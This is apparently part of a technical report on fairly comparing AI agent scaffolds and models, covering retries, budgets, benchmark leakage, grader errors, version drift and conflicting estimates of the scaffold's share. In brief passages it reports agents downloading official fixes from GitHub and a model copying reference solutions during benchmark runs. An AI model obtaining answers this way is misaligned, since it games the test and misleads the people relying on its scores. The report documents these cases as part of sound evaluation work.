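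Testing whether better models need a coded decision less requires running the hand-over test with at least two models, which again makes a grid of four cells. AIRA2 has three of them: Gemini 3.0 with fixed operators, Gemini 3.0 with agent loops, and Gemini 3.1 with agent loops. It lacks Gemini 3.1 with fixed operators. If that version trailed Gemini 3.1 with agent loops by more than the 5.5, 3.2 and 2.3 points found for Gemini 3.0, the newer model would be making better use of the freedom that agent loops give it. If the gap were smaller, the newer model might be writing programs that need less repair.

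Ninety 72-hour runs on eight GPUs each would take 51,840 GPU-hours. Stopping each run after three hours would reduce the total to 2,160 GPU-hours, and the older model gained most from the agent loops at three hours.

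## Keeping compute, retries and benchmark tuning out of the comparison

A crossed grid or a hand-over test should change only the model, the scaffold or one decision. In many published comparisons, though, the winning system also had more attempts, a larger budget or some knowledge of the test. Readers can mistake any of these advantages for a better workflow or model.

### Retries and pass@k

In the 2024 MLE-bench experiments, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions and GPT-4o in 8.7%, both using AIDE with one attempt per competition. Chan and colleagues estimated that six attempts per competition would raise GPT-4o's rate to 17.0%. A workflow that restarts GPT-4o six times therefore matches o1-preview only when o1-preview gets a single attempt. o1-preview's rate also roughly doubles with six attempts, so it still wins medals about twice as often as GPT-4o when both get the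 same number of attempts.

These figures use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chan and colleagues made n attempts at each competition (36 with GPT-4o, 16 with o1-preview), counted the c attempts that won a medal, and averaged this over the competitions:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k picks failed. A competition with three medals in 36 attempts has a pass@1 of 8% and a pass@6 of 43%.

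If GPT-4o had the same 8.7% chance of a medal in every competition, it would win one in 42% of them when given six attempts. The actual figure was only 17.0% because its medals came mostly from a few competitions, and retries did little for the others. The gain from retries therefore has to be measured rather than calculated from the one-attempt score.

Pass@k also assumes a perfect choice among the attempts, since it counts a competition as a success if any attempt would have earned a medal. A real system has to choose its submission without seeing the test scores. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, report results for both the submission with the best hidden test score ("oracle") and the one with the best validation score reported by the agent. When their agent made a series of independent attempts over 24 hours, the submission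 it chose scored 6.8 percentile points below the oracle. For a single continuous session of the same length, the gap was 1.9 points.

Running three such sessions in parallel raised the oracle percentile from 69.3 to 71.8, but the medal rate of the agent's own choices went from 55.7% to 52.4%, a difference well within the noise. A gain that appears only in the oracle score comes from extra attempts that the system can't yet exploit. Controlling for this means giving every system the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing among them, and also reporting the one-attempt score.

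### Equal time, steps, tokens or money

Two systems can have equal budgets by one measure and very unequal ones by another:

| Held equal | Still free to differ | Systems that tend to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Parallel runs, hardware, speed of the model's server | Those that do many things at once |
| Steps | How much work one step contains | Those with large steps, such as AIRA2's long revisions |
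| Tokens | Price per token, time spent training predictive models | Those that write little and train for long |
| Money | Hours and number of attempts | Those with cheap models or discounts for repeated text |

A step limit can change the result considerably. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter coding model on writing methods missing from Django, a Python web framework. The model scored 66.57 without a scaffold. Inside the SWE-agent scaffold, where it had to look up the file contents itself, it scored 39.62 with ten steps and 63.51 with 75. The scaffold therefore seems to lower the score by about 27 points with ten steps and about 3 with 75.

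A short time limit would also tend to favour independent attempts over methods that refine earlier programs. In the tests by Brilliantov and colleagues, independent attempts did well early on and then improved more slowly than the refinement methods, though the final differences were not significant.

Which scaffold does better can depend on whether they are compared at equal cost or over an equal number of attempts. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at hard tasks and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to detect reliably. Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task and OpenCode cost 1.36 yuan. For the same money, OpenCode could make about three and a half times as many attempts.

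The scaffold with the shortest prompts isn't always the cheapest. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and its growing history made it use the most tokens of the three. The cost also depends on how much the provider charges for repeated input that its server has stored. GLM's provider charged 29% of the full price for this input, and DeepSeek's charged about 3%. Swapping the two price lists changed the size of the cost differences but not the scaffolds' ranking by cost.

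Equal time limits can be unfair for reasons unrelated to the workflow. On the server that Liu and Han used for two of the models, each step in Claude Code took about twice as long because of how its prompts interacted with the server's stored text, so they gave Claude Code a longer limit. In one OpenCode run, nine attempts hit the shorter limit and six of them failed. Liu and Han reran OpenCode with Claude Code's limit to check whether the shorter limit had caused the failures. The rerun had no timeouts, but the number of solved tasks changed by only one.

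Some budgets are hard to enforce. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) could not impose its limit on total tool time inside three existing scaffolds, so it limited each call instead. In such cases, a comparison should report how much each system used.

The budget to match depends on the question, such as time for someone with a deadline or money for someone with a spending limit. To attribute a gain to workflow design, researchers should record all four budgets and compare the systems at several budget levels. Chan and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. A second GPU made no clear difference, and they found no attempt to use it in the logs they read. But AIRA2 depended heavily on its eight GPUs, so identical hardware can still help one scaffold much more than another.

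A published advantage can disappear when these conditions are matched. Brilliantov and colleagues note that MLE-bench results almost always come from different models and hardware, and that the margins between systems can be smaller than the spread between runs. When they gave every system the same model, one GPU and 24 hours, none of four published research scaffolds beat a single session of a plain coding agent, whichever frontier model they used.

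### A 40-fold difference in tokens

Systems with similar scores can differ greatly in what they consume. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with one attempt per task and a limit of 15 minutes. They divided all the tokens used, including those spent on failures, by the number of solved tasks:

| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
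|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. Only the 8-point gap came close to statistical significance. OpenCode had no turn limit and the others stopped at 40, but this explains little of the difference because most OpenCode attempts ended before 40 turns.

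The factor of 40 is probably too high. With Qwen, Goose averaged 18 turns per task, which works out to about 750 tokens per turn, compared with 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent that resends its instructions and history at every turn would be unlikely to use so few. Vats and Golev used a single total reported by Goose, but for the other two scaffolds they added up input, output and stored tokens. They consider the ratio robust but say that differences in token accounting probably explain part of it. Goose's total may leave out most of the repeated text. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, whose tokens they counted in the same way, differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

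Liu and Han used one price list per model and found that the most expensive scaffold cost between 3% and about 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model and the tasks. Token counts are a useful control only if they come from the same source for every system, preferably the model provider's records.

### Scaffolds and models that know the test

A scaffold can do well because its designers knew what kind of task it would face. AIDE's lead over OpenHands on MLE-bench, for example, comes partly from its developers' knowledge of Kaggle competitions. That knowledge fairly counts as part of the scaffold's contribution on Kaggle, but it may help little with other research.

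The problem is worse when developers adjust a scaffold until its score on the test tasks goes up. That gain shrinks on tasks the developers have never seen. Chan and colleagues provide seven extra competitions for development so that nobody needs to tune on the 75 used for scoring. The stricter control is to freeze the scaffold and then test it on new tasks. *ClawProBench* (2026) recommends that leaderboards regularly add new tasks and label each entry by how much of the benchmark its developers had seen.

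Access to past solutions also inflates scores. When Liu and Han gave their agents web access in early runs, 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model. In the component study, retrieval added 11 points, and a reader who didn't know about the retrieval might credit them to planning or persistence.

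Worked examples in a prompt can also reveal test tasks to the model. One of τ-bench's scaffolds, "few-shot", shows the model example conversations. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, found some of the airline test tasks among these examples and withdrew its few-shot results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* used retail tasks, so this known overlap doesn't directly affect its grid, but the paper advises caution about its few-shot scores.

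*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes optimising a model towards a benchmark, for instance by training it on similar examples, from including the test examples in its training data. To check for memorised answers, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to make them harder to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. Chan and colleagues also compared submitted code with the top 50 public solutions and disqualified anything more than 60% similar. These checks found no inflation in GPT-4o's score, but newer models need to be tested separately.

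### When the scaffold and the scorer both hide the model

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines a benchmark in which the model hardly affected the score. An agent had to download trade records from an unreliable mock service, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the rest. The original scaffold handled retries, pagination, duplicates and submission in code. Two frontier models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer graded the format and the log without checking the records, so invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

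The researchers crossed two scaffolds with two scorers. In the second scaffold the model made all the decisions, and the second scorer compared the submitted records with the true ones. They ran seven models on one task, five times per cell. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Coded scaffold, format score | Coded scaffold, true score | Model decides, format score | Model decides, true score |
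|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

In the coded scaffold, every model submitted the same data, so even a better scorer would have given them all the same score. When the models made the decisions, the format scorer still gave Llama more than half marks for submissions with no correct records. Only changing both the scaffold and the scorer showed which models could do the job. The new scaffold also added the clerical task of writing out every record. When code handled that task, Llama retrieved about 83% of the rows, so its score of zero doesn't mean that it made every decision badly.

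The same paper reports the τ-bench grid from earlier, in which GPT-4o's score changed by up to 0.267 between scaffolds. To check the noise, the researchers repeated one cell, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tool-calling, under the same conditions, and its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. This 0.134 difference is about half the largest scaffold effect, so the 0.267 is a rough estimate.

Two small tests can reveal such problems before any large experiment. The first replaces the model with a simple rule to show how much the scaffold achieves alone. The second gives the scorer a correct, an empty and an invented submission to show what earns a high score.

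Sometimes the grader doesn't run. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a 13-point gap on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard between a general-purpose scaffold and Tool-Calling, which was written for τ-bench. The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, and the general scaffold often stopped without ending it. The grader scored only 51% of that scaffold's attempts, against 98% for Tool-Calling, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Grading them raised the general scaffold's score from 30% to 43%, and the average gap disappeared. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, but the scaffold's score on tasks that required a change also rose, from 28% to 33%. Every comparison should therefore report what share of attempts the grader scored. The leaderboard also recorded exactly double the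 actual cost for about half of the runs.

### Version drift

Scaffolds change quickly, so two results under the same scaffold name may come from different software. To measure this, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, July 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding scaffold Qwen Code with one unchanged model on their own server. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

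The share of solved tasks varied between 23% and 39% across releases with no significant trend, and some of the best results came from early releases. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Two releases a day apart both solved 26% of the tasks, but the newer one used 52% more tokens. It had rewritten search tools and presented their output to the model differently.

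Some of the variation in solved tasks is noise. The two runs disagreed on 12.3% of the tasks. With that much randomness, the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points, so chance could explain much of the 16-point range. Liu and Han also tested a year-old release of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and it came within one task of the current release on 45 hard tasks. The evidence for drift is stronger for cost than for scores.

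Graders change as well. Liu's leaderboard audit describes how an update to the grader of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth without any new runs. Anyone comparing an old result with a new one should use the same versions of the model, scaffold and grader for both, and rerun the old system if its score came from different versions.

### Models trained inside a scaffold

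When developers train a model on work done in one particular scaffold, the model learns that scaffold's tool formats and habits, which makes their contributions to the score harder to separate. Moving the model out of that scaffold removes the scaffold's help and also makes the model worse at using tools, so the drop in score overstates how much the scaffold would help a model that wasn't trained in it. Comparing models inside the scaffold, on the other hand, favours the model that was trained there.

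Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open models before and after such training. The two below learned from work recorded in OpenHands. The figures are percentages of SWE-bench Verified issues solved before and after training:

| Trained model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 29.0 → 52.6 | 23.2 → 44.2 | 18.4 → 8.4 | 8.0 → 37.6 |
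| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 25.2 → 49.7 | 26.8 → 46.0 | 27.6 → 35.8 | 14.0 → 20.4 |

Training raised the Nebius model's score by 24.5 points in OpenHands, the scaffold used for training, but by only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. The other 18.1 points depend on having both the training and that scaffold, and no calculation can divide them between the two. In Claude Code, the gain was only 5.3 points smaller than in OpenHands.

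The SWE-Lego model's score collapsed in OpenCode because the scaffold couldn't read the format of its tool calls, so the collapse is little evidence of its coding ability. But the model gained more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that untrained models' scores vary far less between scaffolds, but those of the untrained Qwen3-32B still range over 21 points. Training a model in one scaffold can produce a gain that depends on that scaffold, but the size of this effect differs widely between models.

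Other 2026 results are also mixed. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that training raised the model KAT-Coder's score by 3.4 points in Claude Code, the scaffold the model's developers use for their results, and lowered it by 0.4 in OpenHands. Training on several formats does not always prevent such gaps. One model trained that way scored about 50% in OpenHands and Claude Code, but 26% in OpenCode and 16% in mini-SWE-agent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model, which was trained on varied tools and formats, transfers well. Liu and Han's runs partly support this. The model solved between 81% and 84% of 445 tasks in each of their three scaffolds, though on the 45 hardest tasks it scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

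Researchers need the model from before training to measure how much of a training gain carries over to other scaffolds, but companies rarely release that version of their commercial models. Outsiders can still run the finished model in the scaffold it trained in and in one it didn't, and report both scores.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Record the exact versions of the model, scaffold and grader, and find out which scaffold the model trained in.
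2. Search the prompts, examples and retrieval sources for test tasks and past solutions, and block network access.
3. Give the scorer a correct, an empty and an invented submission, and run the scaffold once with a simple rule in place of the model.
4. Choose the budget to hold equal, and log time, steps, tokens and money for every run.
5. Give each system the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing its submission.
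6. Rerun one system unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance.
7. Check that the grader scored every attempt, and rerun any that hit a limit the other system didn't have.
8. Repeat the comparison on tasks that the scaffold's developers never saw, and test any model trained in one scaffold in a second one.

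## Why published estimates of the scaffold's share disagree

In spring 2026, two research groups published opposite conclusions within weeks of each other. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of comparable strength, the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* concludes that the base model determines performance and the scaffold contributes little. Both groups ran several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Much of the conflict comes from which models each group chose and which denominator it used to calculate its percentages.

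### The case for the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues call their position the Binding Constraint Thesis and support it with an analogy to control engineering. A model receives only the text that the scaffold prepares, which includes information from earlier steps and reports of errors only if the scaffold adds them. They infer that recovering from errors and staying on track over a long task are properties of the scaffold, and that a better model does not improve them.

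The analogy explains how a bad scaffold can make a good model perform badly, but it doesn't show that the scaffolds people use differ more than the models do. It also understates what a model in an agent loop can do for itself, such as running tests or keeping notes in a file. Zhang and colleagues accept that the question is empirical. They write that a crossed experiment on long tasks would refute their thesis if scores varied more across comparable models than across scaffolds.

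Their own experiment used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for every pair of model and scaffold and a limit of 50 steps per task. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in the prompt, did not retry failed tools and checked nothing. The improved one compressed the history, shortened the tool descriptions and retried after temporary failures. The full one added self-checks at every step, detection of repeated actions and a return to earlier checkpoints. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs:

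| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moves a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moves it by 2.5 to 5. The variance across scaffolds is on average 7.8 times the variance across models. In the logs, agents using the minimal scaffold often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or broke other tests. The full scaffold's checks caught many such failures before submission, which may explain the scaffold's larger effect.

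### Can 100 tasks run twice support gaps of 2.5 to 5 points?

Whether two runs per pair are enough to detect a gap depends on how much scores vary between identical runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks from the same benchmark. With 100 similar tasks, it would be √5 times as large, or about 3.4 points. By their formula, detecting a gap of 2.5 points would then take about 28 runs per pair, and a gap of 5 points about 7. Two runs are roughly enough to detect the scaffold gaps of 8.5 to 13 points, but far too few to detect the gaps between models.

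The experiment's own repeat runs seem much less noisy. In all nine pairs, the two runs differed by at most one task, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the noise is that low, two runs could detect even the small gaps. But if it were as high as Bjarnason and colleagues found, nine pairs would agree this closely in far fewer than one experiment in 10,000. Either these agents were unusually consistent or the second runs were not fully independent of the first.

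Getting similar scores on repeated runs also doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If two models in the same scaffold had different outcomes on 16 of the 100 tasks, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 4 points as an estimate of the gap on similar tasks. Most of the gaps between the models tested would then be within one standard error of zero.

This matters most for the claim about rankings. Zhang and colleagues check nine times whether two models keep their order when the scaffold changes, and count six reversals. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved attempt in 200. Six is also the largest number possible in a grid of this size. Three equally good models, ordered at random in each scaffold, would produce six reversals 47% of the time, so the count is no evidence that the scaffolds favour different models.

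The finding of a large scaffold effect is more reliable, because noise is more likely to exaggerate the small differences between models than to hide them. The whole experiment cost $216, so 28 runs per pair would cost only about $3,000.

The choice of models is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly identical scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). Models that score alike on one coding benchmark will probably score alike on another, so this choice made low model variance likely before the first run. It is consistent with the thesis, which covers only comparable models, but it means the high ratio partly reflects the selection. The gain of 8.5 to 13 points is therefore the more informative result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no test of comparability free of scaffold effects.

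### The case for the model

The opposing study covers more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Some, such as molecular simulation, mostly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, while others, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution, require it to form hypotheses and design experiments to test them. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds, ReAct and tool calling. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as one stream of text. In tool calling, the model provider's software extracts the requests in a structured form.

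The researchers gave each model separate test questions to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from those abilities, the domain and its difficulty level, the individual task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

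The 1.5% covers only the average difference between the two scaffolds. The researchers compared eight versions of their statistical model, and none has a term for the interaction between model and scaffold. The published scores contain a large one. These are the average scores in percent, with equal weight for each of the 17 combinations of domain and difficulty level:

| Model | ReAct | Tool calling |
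|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 32 |

GPT-OSS-120B ranks last with ReAct and second with tool calling. When building a surface for a catalysis study, its score rises from 0 to 100%. Formatting errors probably explain much of this difference. The researchers found malformed responses in 41% of the model's traces, including missing closing tags in ReAct. They deliberately added no repair step, although many practical scaffolds have one.

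The final version of the statistical model also lets ability fit the data much more flexibly than the scaffold, because the effect of ability can differ across 16 combinations of domain and difficulty level while the scaffold's effect is the same in all of them. Two of the other versions let the scaffold's effect vary by domain or by difficulty level, and its share stayed small. These results answer part of the objection, but they don't address whether the scaffold's effect depends on the AI model it is used with.

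The paper also claims that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the way these models reason. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the annotated traces and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. When the researchers gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run, the agents did better on known procedures, but in the domains that required hypotheses, they improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

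That experiment tests the effect of a head start. The study includes no scaffold that enforces a rule, such as refusing to accept a conclusion until the agent has tested it. The 68% and 26% figures also come only from ReAct runs, so they can't show whether the same habits appear in other scaffolds. A separate hand annotation of runs from both scaffolds found 240 explicit planning statements by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ReAct and 34 with tool calling, so the scaffold apparently influenced at least how openly the model planned.

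### Four more comparisons

In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published a repaired version of a popular coding benchmark. To measure the effect of the scaffold, they ran three open-weight models once on each of 642 tasks in three scaffolds. One of these, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing. These are the percentages solved:

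| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The task explains 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65% is variation from attempt to attempt. Two of the three models scored above 95%, so a better scaffold could raise their scores only slightly. The scaffold still affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

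The repair work also weakens one piece of evidence that Zhang and colleagues cite. On the original benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. The gap between six leading models in the standard scaffold was only 4.9 points. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 66% of the original tasks and found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. Some of the 9.5-point gap could therefore come from differences in web access or from faulty grading, though nobody has checked this for those two runs.

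In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used public results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to study accuracy and price together. They first predicted each score from its cost and benchmark, which gave an adjusted R² (roughly, the share of variation explained) of 0.519. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100.

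This result is about accuracy at a given price, not accuracy alone. Stronger models usually cost more, so controlling for cost removes part of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, often the one they were built for, and many of the comparisons use the leaderboard's generalist scaffold as the baseline. The skipped grading and doubled costs that Liu found on that leaderboard could also exaggerate the scaffold's effect. Gundlach and colleagues describe the work as a first pass.

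*Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyzes the same leaderboard task by task, without adjusting for price, and finds no clear difference between the effects of models and scaffolds. In log-odds of success, the standard deviation is 0.78 across models and 0.79 across scaffolds. The 95% interval for scaffolds runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so they could matter hardly at all or more than twice as much as models. The interval is wide because there are only 13 scaffolds, and 11 of them were used on just one benchmark.

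Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered his predictions before collecting data. He tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, with three attempts at each question. GAIA questions are meant for general assistants and require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold is ReAct. In the second, a planner divides the work, an actor carries it out and a rater reviews it. In the third, called planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without access to tools and then carries it out in a fresh prompt.

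On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in its worst scaffold and 84% in its best, excluding attempts affected by a fault in the provider's software. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. The scaffold's effect differed between models in a statistical test. On the harder questions, Opus depended on the scaffold at least as much as the two smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend on it less.

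The 28-point gap also reflects a difference in tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's regression, Opus has almost the same advantage over ReAct in both planning scaffolds, which share their tools, so the tools could explain much of the gap. The comparison is cleaner for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 86.0% on the harder questions as planner-then-executor and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater, using the same tools in both.

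### What each percentage is a percentage of

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Tasks | Repeats and noise | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, closely matched | 3, minimal to full | 100 coding tasks | 2 runs, noise left in | Ratio of 7.8 between the variances of average scores |
| *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* | 3, far apart | 2 simple loops | 8 scientific domains | 5 trials, chance modelled separately | Scaffold: 1.5% of explained variance in log-odds |
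| Dan and colleagues | 3, one clearly weaker | 3 coding agents | 642 coding tasks | 1 attempt, noise in the 65% remainder | Scaffold: 0.29% of all variance in solved or failed |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 | Generalist and specialist | Leaderboard benchmarks | Published scores, noise left in | Gain in adjusted R² after price and benchmark |
| *Agent Evaluation Reliability* | 54, counting effort settings | 13 | 1,117 tasks in 9 benchmarks | Few repeats, chance modelled separately | Standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.79 in log-odds |
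| Starace | 5, from three companies | 3, two with planning | 139 questions | 3 attempts, with confidence intervals | Gap of up to 28 points, no share |

The choice of denominator alone can turn a dominant scaffold into a negligible one. Among the nine average scores in the grid from Zhang and colleagues, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%. Dan and colleagues divide instead by the variance of single attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails. The same calculation for Zhang and colleagues' grid goes as follows:

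1. The overall success rate is 58.1%, so the variance of a single attempt is 0.581 × 0.419 = 0.243.
2. The variance between the scaffolds' average scores is 16.7 squared percentage points, or 0.00167.
3. The scaffold's share is 0.00167 / 0.243, or 0.7%. The model's share is 0.02%.

The scaffold thus accounts for 88% of the variation by one method and 0.7% by the other, from the same runs. The 0.29% from SWE-Bench Pro V2 is low for the same reason. When tasks range from easy to nearly impossible and luck affects every attempt, even a useful scaffold explains little of the variance in single attempts. The difference between a scaffold that solves 53% of the tasks and one that solves 63% would matter to any developer, but it accounts for only about 1% of that variance.

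### Testing the range of models and scaffolds

The remaining conflict may arise because each group sampled a different range of models and scaffolds. Comparing similar models makes the scaffold look more important, and vice versa. We can test this explanation directly by adding or removing a model from the published scores and recalculating the shares. The rows below all use the variation among average scores and leave out noise. The second row includes a hypothetical model that scores 20 points below the average of the other three in every scaffold.

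| Grid | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| The same with an invented weaker model | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Eight scientific domains | 77% | 5% | 18% |
| The same without Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 42% | 55% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| The same without Inkling | 33% | 17% | 50% |

Adding or removing one model can reverse either headline result. Adding one weak model would lower the ratio reported by Zhang and colleagues from 7.8 to about 0.23. In the scientific domains, removing Claude lowers the model's share from 77% to 3%, because the two remaining models have similar averages. A missing scaffold had the same effect on the recomputed MARS grid.

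The range of scaffolds matters less in the coding grid. Without the minimal scaffold, which might seem an artificially weak baseline, the scaffold's share is still 71% and the model's only 4%. The scaffold's share is therefore large more because the models are closely matched than because the baseline is weak.

In the last row, which excludes Inkling from SWE-Bench Pro V2, variance across the two remaining models is slightly larger than variance across the scaffolds. This would formally count against the Binding Constraint Thesis, but the comparison is too weak to refute it. Every remaining score is close to the ceiling, between 95.6% and 97.7%, and almost all the differences are within the noise.

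### What the range leaves unexplained

The same set of scaffolds affects some models much more than others, which the range of scaffolds tested can't explain. Starace's experiment tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the same three scaffolds, but GPT-5.5's scores on the harder questions differed by only 6 points across them. In the scientific domains, switching from ReAct to tool calling lowered Claude's score by about 4 points and raised GPT-OSS-120B's by 28. Likely causes include a model's familiarity with a format and training inside a particular scaffold.

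Scaffolds with very different features can still produce similar scores. The scaffolds in SWE-Bench Pro V2 range from a bare command line to a full set of tools, yet GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored about the same with all of them. Their predecessors, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, scored 13 and 8.5 points higher with Zhang and colleagues' full scaffold than with their minimal one. The newer models may need less help, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. The newer models were tested on a benchmark that left little room for improvement, and they had no step limit, whereas the older models had to finish within 50 steps. Running both generations on the same tasks, with and without that limit, would show which explanation is right.

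The groups also define the scaffold differently. Zhang and colleagues include the list of tools, their descriptions and the format of error messages. In the scientific study, tools belong to the environment and are the same for every agent, so their design can't add anything to the scaffold's 1.5%. In some of its tests, the environment also splits a job into subtasks and passes each result to the next step. By this report's definitions, that is a workflow, but the study doesn't count its effect as part of the scaffold.

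Two analyses of the same leaderboard can also disagree about how stable its rankings are. Gundlach and colleagues report a negative rank correlation between two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published results, so models that ranked higher in one scaffold tended to rank lower in the other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates that scaffolds preserve model rankings better on this benchmark than on any of the other eight, with a score of 0.852 out of 1. The results probably differ because one of the two scaffolds Gundlach and colleagues compared was Claude Code. If Claude Code ran only Claude models, the negative correlation comes from a few closely related models, while the 0.852 score uses all the models and scaffolds.

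### Is the pair the only real unit?

A third position is that the credit can't be divided, because a model needs some scaffold to work on a long task and a scaffold produces nothing without a model. On this view, a score belongs only to the pair, and asking for the model's share is a category error. The strongest support comes from cases like GPT-OSS-120B, which scores 4% in one simple loop and 32% in another, with no more reason to treat one as the model's true score than the other.

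Zhang and colleagues give the best reply. They agree that the argument correctly describes deployment, where a company buys or builds a complete agent and benefits from any improvement to it. But a reader comparing models wants to know what would change if only the model changed. Running two models in the same scaffold answers that question, and the answer is more general if the result holds in several scaffolds. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the scientific domains in both scaffolds, and a rule against comparing models would discard that finding.

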